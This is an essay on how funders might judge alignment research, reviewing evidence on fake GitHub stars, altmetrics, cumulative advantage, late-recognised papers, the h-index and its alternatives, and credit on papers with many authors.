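Suspected fake stars made up about 2% of all stars in the period, but they were concentrated in certain projects. In July 2024, about one in six projects that received at least 50 stars had a fake-star campaign. Among projects with these campaigns, most of those that later disappeared were probably malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots.

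Among the surviving projects that He and colleagues examined, 16.6% were in the AI and language model category, the largest after spam and phishing. Many of these contained code for academic papers. He and colleagues avoided naming individual projects unless they were obviously malicious, so we can't tell from their results whether any alignment tools had fake stars.

Buying fake stars brought projects little real attention. A 1% rise in a project's real stars in one month predicted 0.36% more real stars the next month. A 1% rise in fake stars predicted only 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, and then the relationship turned negative. Fake stars may put people off, or people who buy stars may run worse projects.

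An experiment can separate these explanations better. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen and Sood, 2026) describes one from 2023 that began with 622 new Python packages. Shen and Sood chose 100 at random and asked people they knew to star them, then bought another 50 stars for each of 25 of those packages. By the end of the intervention, the median package with purchased stars had gained 69 more stars than the median package left alone. The extra stars had no detectable effect on downloads over the next five months, or on forks and other activity.

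In a second experiment, they downloaded 4,814 packages 100 times each and compared them with 19,102 others. The added downloads didn't lead to further downloads. This is weak evidence about how people respond to popularity, because PyPI doesn't show download counts and many users would never have noticed the change.

These results contrast with the news-site experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in which one artificial upvote raised a comment's final rating by 25% on average. Shen and Sood suggest that developers check packages more carefully because a bad one can break their own software. But they tested only small increases on new packages, so thousands of fake stars might still have an effect. They also point out that coding agents now choose and install packages with little human oversight, and nobody knows whether star counts influence these agents more than they influence people.

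Fake stars can mislead a funder even if they attract no users. Fifty purchased stars would take a tool from 60 to 110. Before relying on a count, a funder could check whether the stars arrived in a burst, whether the accounts that gave them are new, and whether strangers report bugs or contribute code. Forks alone aren't a safe check, because He and colleagues found a group of suspicious accounts that mostly starred and forked projects, and they suspect that some merchants sell both stars and forks.

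### Social media, blogs and reference managers

Papers without software still attract online attention. In *Do altmetric scores reflect article quality?*, Thelwall and colleagues compared several kinds of attention with expert scores for about 67,000 articles from the UK's 2021 research assessment.

The best measure was the number of people who had saved an article in Mendeley, a program for organising references. It correlated less strongly with expert scores than citations did in all but two of the 34 subjects, but the difference was usually small. Saving a paper is also a way of bookmarking it, so bookmarks aren't necessarily worthless. The people who save papers in Mendeley are mostly researchers, and many probably intend to read or cite them.

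The number of Twitter users who shared an article had an average correlation of 0.18 with the article's score, and the correlation exceeded 0.3 in eight subjects. The correlation for news coverage also exceeded 0.3 in eight subjects but was generally weaker than for Twitter, and the correlation for blogs exceeded 0.3 in five. Reddit and Wikipedia mentions had even weaker correlations in most subjects.

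For judging recent alignment papers, online attention has the advantage of usually appearing before citations do. Thelwall and colleagues consider Mendeley counts a reasonable substitute when a paper is too new to have many citations. These counts were less informative in computer science and mathematics, where researchers often write in LaTeX, a system for typesetting technical documents. Mendeley is less useful with LaTeX.

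Attention data can also be incomplete. Nearly a quarter of the articles had no matching record in the attention database, so Thelwall and colleagues left them out of that part of the study. For some computer science articles, the database had recorded the attention under a preprint instead of the published version. Alignment researchers rely heavily on preprints, so a search for the published paper could make a widely discussed result look ignored.

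The data is also from 2022, before Twitter became X, and people may now share research differently.

### Research that nobody installs

Adoption metrics can't measure most theoretical work. A proof about when an AI system will accept correction may change how researchers design their experiments, but there is nothing to download. The same is true of research agendas, conceptual arguments and advice to governments. A funder that adds stars to a scorecard and gives theorists a zero will favour people who build tools, whatever the quality of their work.

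GitHub stars are also a poor measure of how useful some experimental results are. An interpretability researcher may publish code that demonstrates one surprising fact about a model, and other researchers may need to know the fact without needing to run the code.

The impact of negative results is even harder to measure because they often reduce adoption. Suppose a replication shows that a popular monitoring tool misses an important kind of failure, and ten teams stop using the tool. Its downloads may fall, but the download count won't show that the replication caused the decline. The replication's repository may have only three stars, because few people need to run the experiment again. To find out whether the result mattered, a funder would have to ask the teams why they stopped using the tool.

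## How early attention and slow recognition distort the record

Stars, votes and citations depend partly on who notices a piece of work and when. Attention attracts more attention, and some good work goes unnoticed for years, so anyone who judges research by these counts has to allow for both distortions. A replication with only three stars may be unimportant, or the people who need it may not have found it yet.

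### Why recognised work gets more recognition

*The Matthew Effect in Science* (Merton, 1968) draws on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly said that eminent scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little, especially when the two write a paper together or make the same discovery separately. One physicist had found this irritating when he was young, and later suspected that he was getting credit for ideas other people had worked out first. Merton called the pattern the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse "unto every one that hath shall be given".

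He didn't think the effect was all bad. One study he cites found that any one chemist read only about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals. With so much to choose from, a familiar name can help readers find an important paper, even if the lesser-known co-authors get less credit than they deserve.

Researchers now call the general process cumulative advantage. Price, in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), described it with a simple rule. A paper's chance of getting the next citation is proportional to the citations it already has plus a constant:

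$$P(\text{paper } i \text{ gets the next citation})=\frac{c_i+k}{\sum_j (c_j+k)}.$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of citations paper *i* has and *k* is the constant. Without *k*, a paper with no citations could never get its first. Price suggested setting *k* to about 1, which counts publication itself as a citation.

Suppose two equally good papers start with no citations, and *k* is 1. Each has a 1/2 chance of getting the first citation. If paper A gets it, A's chance of getting the next one is (1 + 1)/(2 + 1) = 2/3. If A gets that one too, its chance rises to 3/4. After 100 citations, every possible split between the two papers is equally likely, so one paper often ends up far ahead:

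| How authors choose which paper to cite | Chance that one paper has at least three times as many citations as the other |
|---|---|
| Toss a coin each time | Less than one in a million |
| Price's rule with *k* = 10 | 4% |
| Price's rule with *k* = 1 | 51% |

Collecting more data doesn't solve this problem, as Bornmann and Leibel point out, because authors' choices aren't independent under cumulative advantage.

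The example shows that luck could produce large differences, but real papers also differ in quality. A famous author may get more citations because of fame or because the work is better. To separate these explanations, researchers need cases where attention changes but the work stays the same.

### The same songs in eight worlds

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, while the others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

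Salganik and colleagues randomly divided the people who saw download counts into eight "worlds". Every song started with zero downloads in each world, and participants saw only the counts from their own world. This let the researchers compare how popular the same songs became in eight separate runs. They measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who saw no counts.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and a song's success varied more from one world to another. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, where the page listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. If research worked the same way, a funder could trust a metric to separate very good papers from very bad ones, but not to rank the many papers in between.

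In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts inverted the apparent popularity of songs in a similar market with 12,207 participants. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

Music is a fairly extreme case, because the only test of a song is whether people like it. Researchers can check whether a method works, which may limit how much attention a weak paper can get. But Salganik and colleagues suspect that social influence is stronger in real markets than in their experiment, because real markets also have advertising and critics.

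### Being first on the list

An example of chance closer to research is a paper's position in the daily list on arXiv, a preprint site. Each weekday, arXiv announces new papers roughly in the order it received them. The order no longer matters the next day, and nobody who finds a paper by searching can tell where it was on the list. Many authors still compete for the top position by submitting just after the daily 4 p.m. deadline.

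Haque and Ginsparg (2009) studied physics papers from 2002 to 2004 and collected their citations in 2008. They separated the papers whose authors had apparently aimed for the top from those that got there by accident, for example because few people had submitted early that day. The table shows how much higher the median number of citations was for papers listed first than for papers further down:

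| Subject | All papers listed first | Papers listed first by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 83% | 44% |
| High energy physics, theory | 50% | 38% |
| High energy physics, phenomenology | 100% | 71% |

The last column is good evidence that visibility itself leads to citations, because these authors hadn't tried to get the top position. The effect was modest in absolute terms, with a median of 12 citations for astrophysics papers that reached the top three by accident and 9 for papers in positions 10 to 40. Authors who aimed for the top also seem to have judged their own work well, and Haque and Ginsparg attribute most of the overall advantage to this.

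The follow-up study *Last but not Least* (2010) found that papers near the end of the list, like those at the top, got more readers and citations. About 85% of computer scientists who read the lists on the website saw them in reverse order, so the last position may have been better than the first for machine learning papers.

Machine learning researchers now also hear about papers on social media. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, examined more than 8,000 papers that influencers had shared on Twitter between December 2018 and October 2023. They matched each one with papers that were similar on nine characteristics. The median citation count of the shared papers was two to three times that of the matched papers.

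That is a large difference, but some of it must come from which papers the influencers chose. They probably share papers they expect to matter, and matching can't correct for qualities that aren't in the data. If influencers choose papers as well as the physicists who submitted just after 4 p.m. did, much of the difference would exist without any tweets. Even so, an assessor who sees an unusually high early count should find out whether a popular account promoted the paper.

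### Prizes and grants

A prestigious award immediately changes a scientist's reputation but can't improve a paper they have already published. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) used this to test the Matthew effect. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints leading biomedical scientists as investigators, an honour that comes with funding. The researchers took papers that these scientists had published before their appointment and paired each with a paper by someone who had won an early-career prize but not the appointment. Both papers in a pair were published in the same journal and year, and had almost the same citation history up to the appointment.

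The effect was small overall. Neither papers published two years before the appointment nor older ones showed a clear gain. Papers published the year before the appointment gained about 24 extra citations over the next ten years, while the matched papers averaged 68 in total. That gain was enough to move a paper from the 72nd percentile to the 81st.

The award mattered more when readers had less information about a paper's quality. The gain was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals and was concentrated in papers on newer topics. Alignment papers are often recent preprints on new topics, so the authors' reputations may matter more than the average result suggests. But the study covered established biomedical researchers, and nobody seems to have done a similar study of alignment researchers.

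Simply comparing famous and unknown authors would have exaggerated the effect. When Azoulay and colleagues looked at papers written after the appointment and matched only the scientists' records, the appointees' papers had about ten more citations each. Requiring the paired papers to appear in the same journal removed more than a third of that difference. The high correlation between authors' prominence and citations among AI safety benchmarks may therefore not be mostly due to fame.

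An early grant can have a large effect without increasing citations. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared people who narrowly won a Dutch grant for recent PhDs with people who narrowly missed it. The two groups' proposals had nearly identical scores, so who won was close to random.

| Later outcome | Narrowly missed the grant | Narrowly won it |
|---|---|---|
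| Applied for the next, mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Winning the first grant brought applicants about €180,000 more in later funding over eight years, not counting the grant itself. But Bol and colleagues found no difference in publications, citations or h-index between applicants just above and just below the funding line.

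A later study by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) covered more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes in four countries. According to RoRI's *Largest study of its kind*, early winners were again more likely to get later grants, mainly because they applied more often rather than because reviewers favoured them. Near the funding line, the advantage was much smaller than in the Dutch study. Later success rates were 20% for winners and 18% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

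An alignment funder that treats earlier grants as part of an applicant's track record may be rewarding a lucky score, or the confidence to apply again. RoRI's Vincent Traag suggests that funders tell rejected applicants how close they came, which would cost very little and might persuade good researchers to try again.

### Papers that take decades to become popular

In a 1955 paper, Eugene Garfield proposed a citation index, the forerunner of the Web of Science database. Other researchers rarely cited the paper for almost 50 years, but citations rose suddenly around 2000. By then, influential papers on networks and on the weaknesses of the impact factor had cited Garfield's later articles, which led readers back to the 1955 paper.

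Van Raan, who studies citation statistics, named such papers "sleeping beauties" and describes them by how long they go almost unnoticed, how few citations they get during that time, and how many they get immediately afterwards. By strict standards they are very rare. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, Van Raan (2015) counted 989,205 physics papers with no citations in their first five years. Only 52 of them, about one in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year over the next two. For medical papers with few or no citations in the first five years, *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) puts the chance of becoming a sleeping beauty at about one in a thousand.

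These numbers depend on where someone sets the thresholds. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoid thresholds with a "beauty coefficient", *B*. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, then measure how far the paper falls below the line along the way:

$$B=\sum_{t=0}^{t_m}\frac{\ell_t-c_t}{\max(1,c_t)}, \qquad \ell_t=c_0+\frac{c_{t_m}-c_0}{t_m}\,t.$$

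Here $c_t$ is the number of citations in year *t* after publication, $t_m$ is the year with the most citations, and $\ell_t$ is the height of the line in year *t*. Consider an invented paper whose best year is its fifth after publication:

| Year after publication | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the line | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Citations that year | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
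| Gap divided by citations (or by 1 if there are none) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The bottom row adds up to *B* = 13. A second paper with yearly citations of 2, 10, 1, 1, 0 and 0 has the same total of 14, but its *B* is 0 because its citations rise straight to their peak. At the end of year 2, the first paper has one citation and the second has 13.

Ke and colleagues calculated *B* for about 22 million papers with at least one citation, from more than a century of research. Most values were low, and only 1% were above about 33. The values formed a continuous range, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Extreme cases are rare, but many papers have a milder delay, which is compatible with van Raan's results. A model based on cumulative advantage alone produced far fewer extreme cases than appear in the real data, because papers that start slowly in such a model usually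 stay behind.

The highest score, 11,600, went to a 1906 chemistry paper that became popular in 2002. Other papers recognized late include a 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics and the paper that introduced Kendall's correlation coefficient. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% got at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Many of these papers apparently went unrecognized until a different group of researchers needed them.

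The extreme scores call for some caution because citations to 11 of the top 15 papers took off between 1997 and 2007, when scientists were publishing far more papers than in the early twentieth century. A paper could therefore gain many more citations per year without becoming much more important relative to others. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that comparing papers of different ages can be misleading. The method also can't find good work that researchers never cited.

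Novel work may be especially likely to gain recognition slowly, because readers don't yet know how to judge it. The Howard Hughes study gives some indirect support, since papers on newer topics gained the most when their authors became more prestigious. If readers look for a sign that unfamiliar work is worth their time, a novel paper by an unknown author will take the longest to get noticed.

### How soon citations become informative

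Most papers aren't sleeping beauties, and their early citations help predict their later ones. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* describes a study by Adams of British papers in the life and physical sciences. For groups of papers, citations after about one year correlated strongly with citations after ten. *Predicting long-term publication impact through a combination of early citations* (2019) concludes that three years of citations are enough, on average, to predict a paper's long-term total with acceptable accuracy. The predictions were less accurate for papers with few early citations, which made up about 14% of the sample after three years.

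Other researchers are much less optimistic about early citation counts. *Which percentile-based approach should be preferred for calculating normalized citation impact values?* (2013) cites a study by Wang that found low correlations between early citations and totals after 31 years, and even lower ones for highly cited papers. In *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, Wang, Song and Barabási (2013) similarly found that physics papers with at least 400 citations after 30 years had misleadingly low counts after two years. Early counts therefore seem to predict later citations better for ordinary papers than for highly cited ones.

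The necessary wait also depends on the field. *Groups of Highly Cited Publications* (2013) tested how long the list of most cited papers takes to stabilize, meaning that at least 80% of it stays the same in the next, longer period. This took three to four years in physics and five or more in mathematics. *Assessing the varying level of impact measurement accuracy* (2018) reports earlier advice to wait more than three years before judging mathematics papers.

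Early citations may also predict later ones poorly in computer science. *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications* (2015) mentions a study in which journals' impact factors predicted later citations better than early citations did, particularly in mathematics and computer science, even though an impact factor contains no information about the individual paper. Machine learning researchers now read and cite preprints within weeks, so citation counts in that field may become informative sooner than these older studies suggest.

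Early citations can predict later ones accurately without measuring quality. In the example with two equally good papers and *k* = 1, the paper that gets the first citation is ahead after 100 citations about 75% of the time. If it gets the first three, it is ahead about 94% of the time.

### Judging alignment papers after two or three years

Someone who assesses alignment research often has only two or three years of citations, and sometimes much less. Many alignment papers are too recent to identify as sleeping beauties, since even a five-year sleep followed by five years of citations takes ten years to observe. Assessors therefore have to rely on citation patterns from older fields, and it isn't obvious which field to choose. Experiments on current language models may get most of their citations quickly, while theoretical work may be cited more slowly, as in mathematics.

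A low early citation count is much weaker evidence of a paper's quality than a high one. Many citations after two years show at least that a paper has found an audience, though luck or publicity may have helped. A paper with only one citation may be poor, or it may address a problem few people can work on yet. For example, a method for supervising systems far more capable than today's might attract little interest until such systems exist.

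The error is less serious when comparing large groups that do similar work. *Predicting long-term publication impact through a combination of early citations* argues that there is no reason to expect some universities to have a larger share of late successes than others in the same discipline. The argument doesn't hold when comparing a theory group with a group that tests language models, because the theorists may well have more papers that gain recognition late. It also doesn't help an individual applicant whose only important paper is recognized late.

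The field's growth also distorts citation counts. If twice as many people publish on alignment this year as last year, a paper from last year has more potential citers now than when it came out, even if it is no more useful. An assessor should therefore compare papers from the same few months, on topics of similar popularity.

Reading a few papers at random can reveal how much the early counts miss. Suppose a funder has 60 recent papers and time to read 20. The funder could read the ten most cited and ten chosen at random from the other 50, rather than the 20 most cited. If three of the ten random papers are excellent, the 40 unread papers probably include others.

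## What the h-index says about an individual researcher

Luck and timing can distort one paper's citation count, but a researcher with many papers is unlikely to be lucky with all of them. This is one reason to combine the citation counts of a researcher's papers into a single number, and the h-index is the best-known way to do it.

The physicist Jorge Hirsch, in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*, proposed the h-index in 2005 for comparing people who compete for jobs, promotions and grants. For example, a researcher whose papers have 50, 18, 7, 4, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4, because five of the papers have at least four citations but only three have at least five. (According to Fraumann and Mutz (2021), in *The h-index*, the letter stands for "highly-cited" and "high achievement" rather than for Hirsch.)

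Consider two invented researchers:

| Researcher | Papers and citations | Total citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Three papers with 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 citations | 9,000 | 3 |
| Lee | Twenty papers with 20 citations each | 400 | 20 |

Lee's h-index is almost seven times as high as Kim's, although Kim has more than 22 times as many citations. Many people would probably prefer Kim's record. *How good is the h-index?* (Borji, 2025) describes an informal LinkedIn poll about three records with h-indices of 100, 10 and 1. Half of the 83 voters chose the record with an h-index of 10, which had fewer papers than the first but more citations per paper.

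### Hirsch's case for the index

Hirsch argued that the alternatives were worse. A count of papers measures productivity but not impact. A popular review article can inflate a citation total, as can a few highly cited papers with many co-authors. If Kim was one of 30 authors on all three papers, the 9,000 citations are weak evidence about Kim. An average per paper penalises people who publish a lot, and a count of papers with more than, say, 50 citations depends on an arbitrary threshold.

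Kim and Lee are also extreme cases. Hirsch found that a physicist's total citations are usually three to five times the square of the h-index. Lee's total equals the square, and Kim's is 1,000 times as large.

Hirsch also looked at physicists who had won a Nobel Prize in the previous 20 years. Their average h-index was 41, and 84% had at least 30, which he took as a sign that the prizes reward a body of work rather than one stroke of luck. But this only shows that few winners have a low h-index. Many people who never win a prize may have a high one, and winning probably attracts some extra citations.

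Hirsch suggested, "with large error bars", that an h-index of 10 to 12 might be typical for tenure at a major research university and 18 for a full professorship. He also warned that a single number is only a rough approximation and that committees should consider many other factors.

Two years later, Hirsch (2007), in *Does the h-index have predictive power?*, tested whether the index predicts what researchers achieve next. He chose 50 physicists who had started publishing around 1980 and compared several measures of their first 12 years with their later citations:

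| Measure after 12 years | Correlation with citations to all papers after 24 years | Correlation with citations to papers from years 13–24 only |
|---|---|---|
| h-index | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Total citations | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Citations per paper | 0.54 | 0.21 |

The correlations in the middle column are high partly because the papers from the first 12 years count on both sides of the comparison. The last column is more relevant to a funder, who pays for new work. A correlation of 0.60 means the h-index accounted for 36% of the variation in citations to later papers. In a second sample, of 27 physicists elected to a fellowship in 1995, the correlation was 0.49.

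The h-index's advantage over other measures may not hold generally. The Scientist's *Impact Forecasts Cloudy* reports a larger study in which researchers in Finland and Italy looked at 476 physicists, 236 cell biologists and 50 mathematicians. They found the h-index, publication counts and citation counts "equally good (or equally bad)" at predicting future impact. Both studies also define success by citations, so a prediction would count as correct even if a well-known researcher's later papers were cited because of the name.

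Hirsch himself later became much less confident in the h-index. In *Superconductivity, What the H?* (2020), he wrote that it can "fail spectacularly and have severe unintended negative consequences". He thinks students are reluctant to question professors with a high h-index, and that referees tend to reject papers that might harm their own h-index.

Hirsch's main example is his own work. For 30 years, he has argued that the standard theory of superconductivity is wrong. Papers on his alternative make up about half of his published work but less than a tenth of his citations. He is certain that they are his most important papers, so he concludes that the index fails in this case.

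That conclusion depends on his theory being right, and he admits that almost nobody else believes it. The papers may have few citations because physicists read them and found them unconvincing. But his h-index would be the same if physicists had wrongly ignored them, so an h-index can't show whether work outside the mainstream is good.

### What the index gets wrong

The h-index's most obvious problem is that it can't exceed a researcher's number of papers. Kim could double the citations to all three papers and still have an h-index of 3. Reaching 4 would take a fourth paper, which would need only four citations.

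The h-index also grows with career length. In Hirsch's simplest model, a researcher publishes *p* papers a year and each paper gets *c* new citations every year. After *n* years, the index is roughly

$$h = \frac{cp}{c+p}\,n.$$

If a researcher publishes three papers a year and each is cited six times a year, their h-index rises by 2 a year. It reaches about 6 after three years and 30 after 15, although the later work is no better than the earlier work.

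Hirsch therefore suggested dividing the h-index by the number of years since a researcher's first paper. He considered a result of 1 typical of a successful scientist and 2 typical of an outstanding one. This can work for people with long careers but is unreliable for beginners, because someone who publishes two papers in their first year and gets two citations for each already scores 2.

As Hirsch noted, the h-index can't fall over time, and it normally doesn't fall even when a journal retracts a paper. *An index to quantify scientific debt* (Zena, 2026) gives the example of the superconductivity researcher Ranga Dias, whose h-index of 19 on Google Scholar still included five retracted papers in July 2026. Without them, it would be between 14 and 19, depending on how many citations his other papers have.

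Zena proposes adding up the impact factors of the journals that published the retracted papers and subtracting the total from the h-index. For Dias, this gives 19 − 124 = −105. The proposal addresses a real gap, but it judges papers by their journals, which DORA objects to, and it gives every co-author the full penalty. It would also miss most errors in alignment research, because preprints and forum posts often have no journal to retract them.

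It is also difficult to compare h-indexes between fields. In 2005, the highest h-index Hirsch found in physics was 110, while the ten most cited life scientists had between 120 and 191. The gap was smaller among new members of the US National Academy of Sciences, who averaged 57 in the biological and biomedical sciences and 44 in physics and astronomy. Borji lists the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at 241 and the mathematician John Nash, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on game theory, at 13, but warns that the figures for historical scientists may be inaccurate.

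A researcher's h-index also differs between databases, as the Leiden Manifesto warns. *Research output, citations and impact* (Rath, 2026), a personal page by a University of Amsterdam researcher, lists an h-index of 46 on Google Scholar and 21 in Scopus on the same day. A committee that looks up one applicant on Google Scholar and another in Scopus could easily rank them in the wrong order.

### How two equal gains can reverse a ranking

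A less obvious problem is that the h-index can change who is ahead when two researchers make exactly the same progress. Waltman and van Eck (2011), in *The inconsistency of the h-index*, give several examples. Here is a simplified version of one, in which researchers A and B write two papers together and each paper gets 10 citations:

| Researcher | Papers before | h-index before | Papers after | h-index after |
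|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Five with 5 citations | 5 | Five with 5 citations, two with 10 | 5 |
| B | Four with 10 citations | 4 | Six with 10 citations | 6 |

A's h-index was higher than B's before the joint papers and is lower afterwards. A's index doesn't change because an index of 6 requires six papers with at least six citations each, and A has only two. B's papers already had enough citations, so B only needed more papers.

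*Viva the h-index* (Waaijers, 2011) defends this behaviour. Early in a career, the index mostly follows the number of papers, and later it mostly follows citations. Waaijers considers this a stable feature that people may like or dislike, not an inconsistency. This explains why the reversal happens, but it doesn't give a funder a reason to prefer A before the joint papers and B after them.

The problem also affects groups. Suppose one team has two members with seven papers each and nine citations per paper, and another has two members with six papers each and ten citations per paper. Each member of the first team has an h-index of 7, and each member of the second has 6. But if nobody shares a paper, the first team's joint h-index is 9 and the second team's is 10. A collective h-index, which MATS advertises, can therefore rank organisations in the opposite order from their members' individual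 h-indices.

Waltman and van Eck discuss counting highly cited papers as an alternative to the h-index. If we count papers with at least 10 citations, A goes from zero to two and B from four to six, so B stays ahead. With a threshold of 5, A goes from five to seven and B from four to six, so A stays ahead. The threshold affects who ranks higher, but the order never changes when both researchers gain the same number of highly cited papers.

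Hirsch rejected such counts because the threshold is arbitrary. Waltman and van Eck reply that the h-index is arbitrary too, since Hirsch could just as well have required *h* papers with at least 2*h* citations each. Under that rule, Lee's index would fall from 20 to 10 and Kim's would stay at 3.

### Testing the index against awards

These examples show that the h-index can mislead, but not how often it does. Koltun and Hafner tested the h-index on 4,000 highly cited scientists, 1,000 from each of four fields, in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (2021). They ranked the scientists by h-index and by number of awards, including Nobel Prizes, Turing Awards and memberships of national academies. They then calculated Kendall's coefficient between the two rankings for each year from 1990 to 2019.

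In Scopus data for physics, the correlation fell from 0.34 in 2010 to 0.00 in 2019. Highly cited physicists' average number of co-authors per paper rose from 121 in 2004 to 952 in 2019, because large collaborations list every member on every paper.

The h-frac divides each paper's citations by its number of authors before calculating the index. A physicist with 100 papers, each with 200 citations and 1,000 authors, has an h-index of 100 but an h-frac of 0, because each paper contributes only 0.2 citations per author. Between 1989 and 2019, the h-index's average correlation with awards across all four fields and two databases fell from 0.27 to 0.16, while the h-frac's rose from 0.28 to 0.32.

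The h-frac also predicted awards five years ahead better than the h-index did. When calculated from 2014 data, its average correlation with awards in 2019 was 0.33, compared with 0.24 for the h-index.

A preprint of Koltun and Hafner's study gives the 2019 results for each field:

| Field | h-index (Scopus) | h-frac (Scopus) | h-index (Google Scholar) | h-frac (Google Scholar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
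| Biology | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Computer science | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Economics | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Physics | 0.00 | 0.43 | -0.10 | 0.28 |

Much of the difference between the averages comes from physics. Without it, the h-index averaged 0.23 and the h-frac 0.30. In computer science, the field closest to most alignment research, the h-frac was ahead by only 0.03 in both databases.

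Koltun and Hafner repeated the analysis without scientists who averaged more than 100 co-authors per paper, and the h-index's correlation with awards still declined strongly. They concluded that these huge collaborations are an extreme case of a wider shift towards larger teams. The h-frac also still outperformed the h-index when they used only half of the awards, gave rare awards more weight, or looked only at the less cited half of the scientists.

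They tested several alternatives to the h-index as well. The g-index is the largest number *g* such that a researcher's top *g* papers together have at least *g*² citations. The o-index is the square root of the h-index multiplied by the citations of the most cited paper. The table compares these and two simpler measures for Kim and Lee, along with their average correlations with awards:

| Measure | Kim | Lee | Correlation with awards in 2019 |
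|---|---|---|---|
| h-index | 3 | 20 | 0.16 |
| g-index | 3 | 20 | 0.16 |
| Median citations of the papers that count towards h | 3,000 | 20 | 0.16 |
| Total citations | 9,000 | 400 | 0.14 |
| o-index | 110 | 20 | 0.09 |

The g-index doesn't help Kim, because Kim has only three papers. The last three measures put Kim far ahead, but none of them matched awards better than the h-index did. So a measure that handles one example better may not be better in practice.

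All these correlations look low partly because about three quarters of the scientists had no awards and were therefore tied. With that many ties, even a perfect measure would have a Kendall coefficient of only about 0.64. Comparing pairs of scientists with different numbers of awards may be clearer. In computer science, using Google Scholar data, the scientist with more awards had the higher h-index in about 74% of these pairs and the higher h-frac in about 77%.

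Awards are also a questionable standard for judging the h-index. Committees can see citation counts and know who is famous, so some of the agreement between awards and the h-index may be circular. Awards also often come long after the work, so a researcher whose citations rose quickly after 2010 may not have received one by 2019. This delay could explain part of the falling correlation even if the h-index measured quality perfectly.

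The awards were particularly ill-suited to computer science. At most 16 of the 267 that went to computer scientists were Turing Awards or ACM Prizes in Computing, the only two specific to the field. The rest were fellowships and memberships of American societies and academies, which may reward seniority, service and being known in the United States as much as research.

The scientists in the study were also all highly cited and had more than 50 papers each, or more than 30 in economics. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well either index would work for someone with three papers.

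### Alignment researchers with short or unusual records

Many alignment researchers have very few papers. MATS tracked what its fellows published after the programme, and the median in each of nine cohorts was between zero and three papers. In six cohorts the median was at most one, so at least half of those fellows couldn't have an h-index above 1 from this work. Some will have earlier papers, and the newest fellows had had little time to publish.

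People with short publication records can still find jobs. In a 2025 MATS survey, about a third of the 33 respondents from the two newest cohorts said they had published since the programme, but most said they worked at AI safety organisations. The survey probably overrepresents successful alumni, and it doesn't show how good their work is. Still, an employer who required an h-index of even 2 might have rejected many of the respondents.

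No published study appears to test the h-index against expert judgements of alignment researchers. The h-frac, which divides each paper's citations by its number of authors, isn't much of an improvement for people with few papers. Suppose a new employee at an AI company is listed on three technical reports, each with 300 authors and 3,000 citations. The employee is credited with 10 citations per report, so their h-index and h-frac are both 3. A student who wrote two excellent papers alone can't score above 2 on either measure. Other rules for dividing credit might handle this case better.

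Someone who publishes mainly on forums may have an h-index of zero. For people who post preprints, the score depends heavily on the database. Scopus didn't index arXiv when Koltun and Hafner collected their data in 2020. Google Scholar listed about twice as many publications and citations as Scopus for the scientists in their study. Google Scholar is therefore usually the better choice for alignment researchers, though its data contains more errors and some researchers inflate their profiles.

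A high h-index can also come from work on a different subject. A professor who spent 20 years on computer vision and moved to alignment last year may have an h-index of 50 without a single alignment paper. That h-index may be good evidence of general research ability, but it is weak evidence that the professor understands the problems a safety funder cares about. The funder would have to look at the professor's recent papers separately to judge that.

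Instead of relying on the h-index, evaluators can ask people who have worked with an early-career researcher. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and recommended standardised mentor evaluations as one way to improve hiring. But MATS also found that its mentors' ratings of different qualities, such as research execution and knowledge of AI safety, mostly reflected one overall impression of the person.

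The h-index is meant to summarise a list of papers too long to take in at a glance. Most early-career alignment researchers have a list short enough to read in full, so an application form could instead ask for each paper's title, citation count and date, and what the applicant contributed.

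## How to divide credit on papers with many authors

When a paper has many authors, an applicant's contribution to it matters more and is harder to guess. Reports on AI models have some of the longest author lists. Google credits 3,295 people for *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on a family of its models, according to Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*. *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 71 contributors to an audio model.

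Alignment papers usually have fewer authors, but *Sleeper Agents* has 39 and *Towards Monosemanticity* has 25. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has nearly 30, from more than a dozen institutions.

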